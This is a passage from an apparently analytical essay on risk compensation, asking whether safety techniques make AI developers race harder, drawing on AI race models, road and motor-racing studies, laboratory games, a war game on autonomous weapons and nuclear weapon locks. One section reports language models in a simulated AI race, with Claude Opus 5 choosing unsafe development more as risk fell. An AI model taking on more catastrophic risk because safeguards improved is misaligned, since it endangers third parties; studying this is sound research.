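With W = 100, L = 0, p = 20% and D = 1,000, going first is worth −120 and going second is worth −200. Both players would rather that nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs fall to −1,920 and −2,000, but the advantage of going first is still 80. A worse disaster therefore widens the region, because deployment brings an expected loss in more cases and neither player gains a reason to wait. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller disasters serving as warnings would not slow the race.

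A safety technique that cuts p to 5% raises the payoff from going first to 45, which moves the players out of the region. This is consistent with Tan's finding that the gap between the competitive outcome and the socially best one narrows as safety research nears completion.

A safety technique can also start a race that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose that deploying lowers the first player's payoff by 85. When deployment carries a 20% risk, the advantage of going first is only 80, so neither player deploys. If the technique cuts that risk to 5%, the advantage rises to 95, and each hurries to go first. The actual risk has risen from zero to 5%, and both players expect to be worse off because of the technique.

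Tan contrasts this race with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. A safety technique that reduced the expected harm below that advantage would remove the reason for restraint.

The models differ mainly in how much a player can reduce the total risk by waiting. In Tan's race, waiting doesn't reduce it, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. In Gan's model, a lab can remove the hazard that its own research creates, which is a third of the total. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can remove all of the risk, provided that its rival slows down in return. When waiting reduces the risk more, a player has more reason to hold back, so a safety technique can reduce its restraint by more.

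## Field data from roads and motor racing

The models of firms and states allow almost any offset, so it has to be measured, but no AI catastrophe has happened that could supply the data. Road data are plentiful because millions of people drive, many crash, and governments and carmakers keep changing how safe cars are. After fifty years of research, the offset on the roads usually looks partial, though it varies a great deal with the kind of safety measure. Two economists with long experience of this literature doubt that most of it can measure the offset at all. Unlike ordinary driving, motor racing offers a prize for finishing ahead of other people.

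### Peltzman's projection

In the mid to late 1960s, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the American government began to require new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. To estimate how many people would have died without these rules, Peltzman worked out how the national highway death rate had moved with income, alcohol consumption and other variables before the rules, then used that relationship to project the rate for the years that followed. The actual rate was about the same as the projected one. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of: "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

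Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman's claim that the rules protected people inside cars, but that extra deaths among people outside them left the total unchanged. Risk compensation would produce this pattern, because a seat belt protects a driver who takes more risks but not the pedestrian he hits.

The evidence is indirect, however. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out that nearly all the early studies inferred riskier driving from one of two findings. Either pedestrians and motorcyclists faced more danger after cars became safer, or the rules saved fewer lives than engineers had predicted. Neither finding comes from observing drivers directly, and the second could also mean that the engineers were too optimistic.

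Peltzman's result also depends heavily on the projection of deaths without the rules. If the projection is 50,000 deaths a year and 50,000 people die, the rules seem to have saved nobody. But if that projection is 10% too low, they saved 5,000 people a year. An error of that size is hard to rule out because national figures provide only one observation a year. Peltzman's shorter account, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), is more guarded and calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

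Robertson, who thought that seat belts and new car designs had substantially reduced deaths, went on to examine individual vehicles in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981). He used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, he found substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile in cars that met the federal standards. Those cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's account implies they should have had more. Robertson estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives in four years.

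The drivers of newer, regulated cars may have differed from the drivers of older ones in ways that Peltzman's figures don't capture. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. The evidence for a complete offset is therefore weak, although none of this shows that the true offset was zero.

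### The Munich taxis

Drivers choose their cars, which is a problem for all these comparisons. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study of Munich taxis that dealt with this by randomly assigning drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes. These brakes keep the wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, so the car stays steerable and usually stops sooner on a wet road. They had done well in tests but were still rare in traffic. The researchers set out to test Wilde's prediction that such a device wouldn't reduce accidents in the long run.

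An analysis of earlier German crashes had predicted that anti-lock brakes would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. The taxis with the new brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall difference, and their drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice. Wilde cited the result in support of risk homeostasis. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans concludes from the same crashes that total harm probably fell, because the crashes that bolder driving seemed to have caused were less severe than those the brakes had prevented. The offset was about 1 for the number of crashes but probably below 1 for harm.

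Even the first of these figures is uncertain. A real benefit of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed when the predicted benefit is only 10% to 15%. Taxi drivers also earn more by finishing trips sooner, so they may compensate more than people driving to work.

Later evidence on anti-lock brakes is also mixed. In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found that cars with anti-lock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often. Either overconfidence or unfamiliarity with the brakes could explain why more cars ran off the road. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that drivers generally knew little about how anti-lock brakes worked. Among men up to 55, those who had the brakes but knew little about them reported about as many accidents as drivers without them, and those who knew more reported fewer. If risk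 compensation were the main problem, one might expect the drivers who best understood the brakes to exploit them most. However, well-informed drivers may simply be more careful.

### Belts and airbags

Seat-belt laws offer another way around the problem of choice, because they get people to wear belts who otherwise wouldn't. In a 2003 paper, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that passed such laws at different times. Schneier (2008) brought their work to a wider audience in *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*. They found that belt use reduced traffic deaths, though by less than the federal government had estimated, and they found no significant sign that belts made people drive more carelessly. The shortfall can be explained without compensation, possibly because the riskiest drivers are the last to buckle up.

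Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied individual drivers instead of states. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996, when airbags and anti-lock brakes were still becoming common. About 270 drivers switched to a car with airbags in that period, and about as many switched to one with anti-lock brakes. The researchers estimated accidents and the choice of car together, using insurance discounts and past ownership of the devices to predict who would buy them. Careful drivers were more likely to buy them. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

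The data from Winston and colleagues can't support so firm a conclusion. Their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Their central estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly 70% to a rise of nearly 30%. The size of the offset also depends on how far engineers expected airbags to reduce injuries. The main text reports a forecast of 20%, which would make the offset zero at the central estimate. A footnote uses a figure of up to 40%, which would make it one half. Winston and colleagues acknowledge in the footnote that they can't reject partial or complete offsetting, and they had no information on how fast anyone drove.

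Winston and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Peterson, Hoffer and Millner, which found that injury claims rose for car models after airbags were added. Harless and Hoffer later questioned that result because the data included rental cars, whose drivers did not choose to have an airbag and may not drive like owners.

### The usual offset

Sorting the road studies by what drivers notice makes them easier to reconcile. Evans does this in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, which compares the effects of 24 changes to cars, roads and rules with what engineers would have expected. Drivers respond most to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, tyres or acceleration. In one of his own experiments, people waited at a junction on a private road and chose the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. More powerful acceleration gave them an extra half second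 of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them but kept a larger margin against skidding.

Evans finds no measurable response to safety features that drivers can't notice, such as beams inside car doors, and little response to features that make a crash more survivable but no less likely. For compulsory seat belts, his estimate corresponds to an offset between −0.2 and 0.1, so drivers may even have become slightly more careful. He suggests that death in a crash is too improbable and abstract to affect most people's driving, whereas a likely $20 fine slows them down. However, *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) found that car insurance increased traffic deaths in American states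 between 1970 and 1998. This is moral hazard rather than risk compensation, but it suggests that drivers pay some attention to what a crash would cost them.

A measure can also backfire when people overestimate how much it protects them. One study that Evans describes compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Vehicles hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. More people used the painted crossings, but the number hit per user was still about twice as high. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel more secure without making drivers more careful.

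For most measures, then, the offset lies between zero and one. A literature review by the Flemish research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) likewise finds evidence, in both individual driving and accident figures, that changes in behaviour sometimes offset the intended effects of road safety measures.

This evidence counts against Wilde's claim that risk returns fully to its old level. Deaths per mile in the United States were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour or per person, and cars have become faster, but even if average speeds had doubled, the risk per hour would have fallen by a factor of five. Deaths per person have not followed the same path, because Americans drive so much more. A defender could apply the theory to that measure instead, but it would then predict little about how a safer car affects its driver. Wilde's supporters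 also cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, and that deaths were back at their old level within two years. But Peltzman's theory also predicts that people's caution would wear off, because the switch frightened them without making the roads permanently more dangerous.

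In the most recent review, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) are much less confident about the whole field. They argue that studies based on police accident reports can't show what a safety device does, because the reports leave out every trip that ended safely. Researchers also can't observe differences in drivers' appetite for risk, which influence what people drive, when and where. On test tracks and in simulators, nobody risks injury or money, so drivers have no reason to compensate. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in studies of state or national totals when a change in the law comes close to a natural experiment, although such studies can answer only a few questions.

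One method they criticize, introduced by Evans, compares a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same crash. It measures how well belts protect people in a crash, not whether belted drivers crash more often. The criticism is correct, but it applies less to his estimate of the offset, which compares the protection belts give in crashes with the actual fall in deaths as more people wore them. Any change in how people drove would show up as a gap between the two. By Maheshri and Winston's own criteria, the evidence on belt laws is among the better evidence available, and it points to a small offset.

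### Stock cars and Formula One

NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, comes closer to a controlled experiment than public roads do. Its drivers are all experts and race similar cars, and it decides what safety equipment they use and records every race. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that he could in effect compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

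Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, applied this idea to races from 1972 to 1993. They couldn't observe recklessness directly, so they tested whether drivers had more accidents as the cars protected them better. According to Building Speed, a website on the science of racing, they mainly found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 2% more accidents, each 10% less likely to injure someone, injuries fall by 8.2% and the offset is about 0.18. In its conclusion, reproduced in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010), the paper also reports that total injuries fell.

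Accidents are an imperfect sign of recklessness, because closer racing or a more crowded track can cause them even if no driver takes more risks. Because the mix of drivers also changed over two decades, Sobel and Nesbit looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that they too had more accidents as their cars became safer.

*More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) notes that the earlier paper's data did not cover the restraint that keeps a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, compared races before and after a rule required drivers to wear it, and found more accidents on the track after the rule. According to Econlib, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared. But the risk to spectators and pit crews, who don't wear the restraint, went up. An offset calculated only from drivers' injuries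 would leave out this added risk.

ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* describes cushioned walls and stronger seats introduced in the same years as the head restraint, so a comparison of races before and after the head restraint rule may credit one device with the effects of several. Together, the changes saved lives. NASCAR had more accidents than five years earlier but fewer injuries, and nobody died in competition in 3,000 crashes. At the American highway rate of about five deaths per 1,000 crashes, 15 people would have died.

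The Formula One result is worse. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* finds that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and estimates that this completely offset the safety changes between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver. The estimate deserves less weight than the NASCAR results because few people drove in Formula One and the cars changed in many other ways over those eleven seasons.

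| Setting | Safety change | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|
| American roads, Peltzman | Federal standards of the 1960s | About 1 |
| American roads, Garbacz | The same standards | Little or none |
| Munich taxis | Anti-lock brakes | About 1 for crashes, probably below 1 for harm |
| Private-road experiment, Evans | Better acceleration | About 0.75 |
| Public roads, Evans | Compulsory seat belts | −0.2 to 0.1 |
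| NASCAR, Sobel and Nesbit | Safer cars, 1972–1993 | About 0.2 |
| Formula One | Safer cars, 1963–1973 | About 1 for driver casualties |

By these figures, racing drivers don't always compensate more than ordinary drivers, since the NASCAR offset is well below what Peltzman claimed for ordinary motorists. But seat belts are the fairest comparison, because much racing equipment, such as harnesses and head restraints, also makes crashes more survivable without preventing them. Ordinary drivers hardly respond to seat belts, whereas all three racing studies found that drivers took more risks when crashes became more survivable.

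Rivalry is one explanation, since a driver who squeezes through a small gap may gain a place. Another is that racing drivers face a greater risk of death and so have more reason to consider it. Evans calculates that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 have historically died at 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary drivers. He doubts that the same process governs behaviour at such different levels of danger, and he thinks ordinary people would also drive more carefully if their cars carried dynamite that would explode at the slightest impact. No racing study varied the intensity of competition while holding the danger constant, so the field data can't separate the two explanations.

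The NASCAR offset may be small because drivers were holding little back. The driver Jeff Burton told ABC News that nobody thinks about safety at 200 miles an hour, which suggests that drivers were already near their performance limit. A driver who crashes also still loses the race, however well his seat protects him. Formula One drivers in the 1960s probably had more reason to hold back.

### What carries over to an AI race

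Researchers could estimate these offsets because crashes happen often. Winston and colleagues had more than 6,000 yearly driving records and still couldn't tell a large benefit from none, because serious injuries were so rare. After 3,000 NASCAR crashes without a death, a standard statistical rule puts the chance of dying in one at no more than about 0.1%. If an AI company released ten equally dangerous systems without a catastrophe, by the same rule the risk from each could still be as high as 26%. Nobody will therefore measure the net effect of an AI safety technique on catastrophic risk in the way Sobel and Nesbit measured injuries. People can observe the behavioural half of that effect, which is whether developers who get the technique build more capable systems or release them sooner.

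Even drivers, who see accidents regularly, can forget a danger once the deaths stop, and AI developers have no memory of such a danger. Building Speed counted only eight full-time NASCAR drivers in 2015 who had been racing in 2001, when drivers still died on the track, and raised the concern that the rest had no memory of the danger.

Evans's distinction between safety people can feel and safety they can't may also apply to AI. A technique that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably is like better brakes, because its developer sees the benefit every day and can use it to build a more ambitious product. A technique that only makes a remote catastrophe less likely is like a beam inside a car door, and a developer who never gave the catastrophe much thought has little reason to respond to it. A developer who took the danger as seriously as a Formula One driver did in 1963 might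 respond strongly to both. A third kind of measure, such as a safety test or label, could reassure people more than it protects them, as the painted crossings did.

Maheshri and Winston expect self-driving cars to make safety research easier, because a passenger can't respond to a safer car by driving it faster and can only choose when and where to travel. Instead, the carmaker decides how to use a safety gain, and may allow the system on city streets, as in the example from Jensen and colleagues.

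The findings on injuries to pedestrians and pit crews are harder to apply to AI, because a seat belt protects only the person wearing it, whereas a technique that prevents an AI catastrophe protects the developer, its rivals and everybody else. A closer parallel would be a technique that deals with one danger but encourages a company to create another. Suppose better control methods make a company confident that its model won't act against its instructions, so it releases the model to far more customers. The methods don't stop customers from giving the model harmful instructions, so the people those customers target, like the pedestrians, face an added risk that the safety measure doesn't reduce.

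## Laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments let researchers change the danger while keeping everything else the same, which they can rarely do on roads and racetracks. However, participants usually play for a few pounds or for nothing, and nobody risks an injury.

### Helmets

Safety equipment might make people bolder even about dangers it can't protect them from. Gamble and Walker (2016) tested this in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. They told 80 people that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study. About half wore the eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and the rest wore it on a baseball cap. Each person then inflated balloons on a screen. Every pump added fictional money, but each balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, which wiped out its earnings. On the balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets averaged 40 pumps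 per balloon and people in caps averaged 31.

A helmet doesn't make a balloon on a screen less likely to burst, so Peltzman's theory can't explain the difference. Gamble and Walker suggested that wearing the helmet made people think of protection without realizing it. The extra risk also did no harm. If every bursting point was equally likely, the most profitable plan was to stop at 64 pumps, and the people in helmets came closer to that number.

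The evidence that wearing a helmet increases risk taking is too weak to support the suggestion, in the University of Bath announcement *helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking*, that the finding might apply even to decisions on the battlefield. Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, pointed out that the experimenters knew the hypothesis and fitted the headgear themselves, so they could have conveyed their expectations to participants. The helmet also had an even larger effect on sensation-seeking scores, which are supposed to reflect a stable personality trait, and the original paper didn't explain why.

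Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different gambling game. The helmet wearers took no more risks overall than the other group and scored about the same on sensation seeking. But with only 20 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports that two much larger replications, with 1,104 participants, failed to support a similar claim, that reminders of God make people feel protected and so take more risks.

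Gamble and Walker also discuss experiments in which people cycled down a steep hill, where a helmet does offer some protection. Regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without one, but people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode no faster with one. Compensation may therefore appear only once people are used to the protection, so a short experiment could miss it.

### An AI race for two players

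The closest laboratory test of risk compensation in an AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment, and paired them as rival companies.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also pays more in every round, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. Starting with the fifth round, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

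Unsafe development carries a risk only for players who win or tie. They may suffer a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time faces a 45% risk if the maximum is 90% and a 5% risk if it is 10%.

Lowering the maximum works like a safety technique because it makes each Unsafe choice less dangerous without changing how much speed or money the choice brings. It helps the most reckless players most, as do the techniques that firms in the tradeoff model convert into performance.

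### What happened when the danger fell

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also registered the prediction that people's taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would affect their choices in the race, but it had no detectable effect.

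Players who cared only about money should have responded strongly to the maximum risk of a setback. Suppose a player's rival always chooses Unsafe. If the player does the same, they tie, and at a maximum risk of 90% each can expect only 6.8 units because a setback will probably wipe out the winnings. A player who chooses Safe once and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, gets no prize but takes no risk, and can expect 16.6 units. At a maximum risk of 60%, each player in a tie can expect 27.2 units, so always choosing Unsafe earns more.

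Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population in which strategies that earn more tend to spread. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this model in *Humans Are More Diverse* and reported the predictions of its main version. The table compares these predictions with the participants' choices from the second round on. It also shows the setback risk for a winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average participant.

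| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Unsafe choices by participants | Winner's risk at the participants' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 98% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 99% | 64.0% | 6% |

In the model, cutting the maximum risk from 90% to 60% raises the risk for a winner who chooses Unsafe at the average rate from about 2% to 59%. Among the participants, that risk fell from 51% to 33%, almost exactly as it would have if nobody had reacted. Unsafe choices would have had to rise by 28 percentage points to offset the cut completely. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that chance could hide a rise of about 5 points, or somewhat more because paired players influence each other. The model could match the participants' behaviour only in a version where payoffs have little influence on which strategies spread.

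This is good evidence that people don't finely adjust their behavior to the level of risk when the danger is high, at least when they are new to the game. But each participant played only one race at one maximum, so nobody saw the technology become safer. People might still respond to being told that the danger had just fallen by a third, even if they barely distinguish a 60% maximum from a 90% one when they see only one of them.

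The 10% treatment should be read separately because Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing the first results, outside their registered plan. Unsafe choices were about 8 percentage points more common than at the higher maximums, the direction risk compensation predicts. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it isn't significant in regressions that account for the pairing and for participants' backgrounds.

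Those backgrounds differed a lot because the researchers collected the data for each maximum on different dates. South Africans made up 69% of the group at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. About a third of recruits for the 10% treatment didn't finish, compared with about a fifth at 60%.

Even if the rise in Unsafe choices is real, it cancels only about 3% of the benefit of cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10%. Under the game's rules, the offset could not have exceeded about 16%, because a winner who chose Unsafe in every round would face only a 10% risk. The players were also close to a performance limit, whereas an AI developer might respond to a large safety gain by building something far more ambitious. The comparison between 90% and 60% is more informative, because the rules allowed an offset of up to about 150% and the participants produced roughly none.

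A setback in this game also harms only the player who suffers it. A player who falls behind keeps the money from each round and escapes all risk of a setback, whereas the loser of an AI race can still be harmed by a disaster that the winner causes. A shared danger would remove this reason to stay behind, though it might also make players more careful for each other's sake. Companies and governments have far more at stake than £2 and can spend months studying the odds, so they might respond more precisely than these participants. Since everyone in the experiment had a rival, it can't show whether rivalry strengthens or weakens compensation.

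### Responding to the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han found no effect of risk in their registered comparison, then looked for other patterns in the data. The results of that search are exploratory, so a new experiment needs to confirm them.

Participants tended to copy their rivals, which was the clearest pattern in the results. In a regression controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a difference in probability of about 20 percentage points for a typical participant. If each developer in an AI race matched a fifth of whatever its rival added, instead of half as in the earlier example, rivalry would enlarge the response to a safety technique by only about a quarter.

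Some of this association may come from pairs in which both players happened to favour Unsafe, rather than from copying. When the researchers used a model that gives each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, the estimated effect of the rival's move on a player who had just chosen Safe dropped by more than half and fell just short of statistical significance. But players who copy each other also end up with similar tendencies, so this model may remove some real influence.

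The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that leaders chose Unsafe slightly more often. Cause and effect are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead. Reckless players therefore tend to lead, which could hide a real tendency for people to gamble when they fall behind.

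Older tournament experiments give more support to the idea that competitors who are behind take more risk, which also underlies the frustrated laggard in the model of rival states. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. The results also varied with gender, earlier wins and losses, and the details of the contest. But these experiments mainly changed prizes and standings, so they don't show how competitors respond when the same gamble becomes safer.

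### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% of the time (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) and 83% of the time (Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), compared with 56% for the human participants.

Unlike the humans, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 compensated strongly. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Making the technology safer thus raised the winner's risk of a setback from about zero to about 10%, which more than offset the safety improvement. Like Trammell's company, the players didn't lose by this, since two companies that always choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10% can expect 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe.

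These choices are weak evidence about AI systems in general. Pham and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison. The choices also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let such a system decide how to use a safety gain, the company's instructions could affect the decision more than the size of the gain.

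### A war game with a more accurate weapon

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, varied the safety of a military technology in a war game with 214 national security experts. The experts formed 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. A naval commander wanted permission to use a new AI system that could pick targets and fire at them on its own. The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70% to 85% of the time, and told others 95% to 99%. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it.

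The teams could recommend letting the system fire by itself, letting it choose targets for a human to fire at, or leaving both decisions to humans. If people compensate for safety, teams with the more accurate system should have recommended giving it more freedom. Greater accuracy also makes a weapon more useful, which is another reason to rely on it. According to the briefing, full autonomy would raise combat effectiveness by 25% to 30%. But neither accuracy nor training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended.

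The experiment had only about 24 teams in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If half the teams in one group chose an option, the share in the other group would have had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. The experts also faced a scripted opponent and knew that no one would die if the weapon made a mistake.

The same teams did respond to their rival's intentions. In the second half of the game, after the system had fired on Chinese vessels and killed people, the researchers varied whether China seemed eager to escalate or content with the status quo. This changed the teams' recommendations, although they were now choosing among diplomatic, economic and military responses rather than deciding how much autonomy to give the weapon.

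## The record of states: nuclear safety devices and autonomous weapons

In the early 1960s, the American government faced a real version of the choice that the experts made in the war game. It decided to put locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe and sent many more weapons there at about the same time. Declassified papers suggest that commitments to allies and fear of the Soviet Union drove the expansion, although the timing looks like risk compensation. The papers also suggest that the prospect of locks made the expansion easier to accept.

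### Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. It guards against use by a rogue officer or by an ally that seizes a weapon stored on its territory. Stafford and colleagues list PALs among the choices that trade military capability against shared safety, along with keeping weapons on high alert and delegating authority to use them. A government that trusted its locks could compensate by sending weapons to more bases, keeping more on alert or letting lower-ranking officers fire them.

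By 1961, the United States had placed about 500 warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American officers kept custody of them, but for some missiles this meant only that an American held one of the two launch keys. The Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes this custody as hanging by "the thin thread" of one key. After taking office in January 1961, President Kennedy held back further warheads for allied forces while his advisers studied the problem.

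He let the shipments resume in April 1962. According to *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, explained the decision to members of Congress on 1 May. About 1,000 more warheads would go to Europe, bringing the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July.

The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the shipments until plans to install PALs were under way. Gilpatric's account partly supports this. He told Congress that the Defense Department had decided to resume shipments in light of its studies and new measures to protect the weapons. This evidence suggests that the prospect of safer weapons helped end a period of restraint.

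But Gilpatric also said that the United States would ship the warheads before installing the locks. He didn't want to wait because the country had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear weapons, which in his view committed it to supplying the warheads, and because NATO's commander wanted his own forces to be able to strike Soviet targets. If the danger of unauthorised use had been the main obstacle, Kennedy would have had good reason to wait for the locks. The papers can't show whether he would have resumed shipments without any plan to install them.

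In June 1962, Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including weapons held by American units and weapons not yet sent there. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who expected the work to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Wiesner thought the locks would probably give decisive protection against a deranged individual, but that they couldn't yet fully protect a weapon seized by an organised group or a foreign power.

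Even if the locks had caused the whole increase in warheads, they could still have lowered the risk of unauthorised use. If every warhead without a lock carries the same risk, going from 500 warheads to 1,580 roughly triples the total, and the locks would have to remove 68% of the risk from each warhead to bring the total back to its original level. If they removed 90%, the extra warheads would offset about a quarter of that reduction. Until the locks arrived, though, the extra warheads only added risk.

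The Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry fired from a recoilless gun, is a rough comparison. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of a National Security Archive commentary, reports that PALs proved too heavy for it. The United States had deployed it in West Germany anyway. This suggests the army didn't require a lock before sending a weapon to the front, although Washington may have worried less about its own infantry than about allied forces.

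Kennedy also remained cautious after ordering the locks. In December 1962 he rejected a Defense Department plan to disperse more weapons to American forces and extended the 1961 limits instead. The department later allowed some increases, but only in places under full American control, such as Guam and ships at sea, where no ally could seize a weapon. Most of the locks had not yet been installed, so his refusal doesn't show what he would have done once they were in place.

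The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe kept rising, to about 7,000 by the late 1960s, but military planners had expected rapid growth before Kennedy ordered any locks. In March 1961, Gilpatric told the White House that the country's requirements for nuclear weapons would double by 1969 under existing plans.

Comparing weapons with and without locks would not settle the matter either. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO locks priority over almost everything else. That August, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off deciding whether to fit locks to Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report. Locks therefore went first to the weapons that the government had already spread widely and worried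 about most, so a comparison could suggest that locks had caused the dispersal even if they hadn't.

### Alert and delegation

The Soviet threat also explains changes in alert better than the locks do. When Kennedy resumed shipments, he kept two-stage weapons, the more powerful thermonuclear kind, off aircraft on quick-reaction alert. He lifted part of this restriction on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Even on Wiesner's fastest schedule, the bombs for allied alert aircraft would not all have had locks until June 1963, so the crisis is the more likely explanation.

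According to Stafford and colleagues, before nuclear weapons had the coded locks called PALs, President Eisenhower secretly authorised American commanders in Europe to use the weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. A PAL let a president take back some of this power by keeping the code at a higher headquarters, but didn't oblige him to. Wiesner pointed out that officers at any level could hold the code, and that giving it to the American guarding the weapon would restore the readiness and level of control that existed before the lock.

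This made PALs unusual among safety techniques. The government could install them without first giving up any readiness, and decide later how much control it wanted. The same feature makes their effect on risk hard to measure, because a lock hardly protects a weapon from a guard who knows the code.

### Warheads that resist accidents

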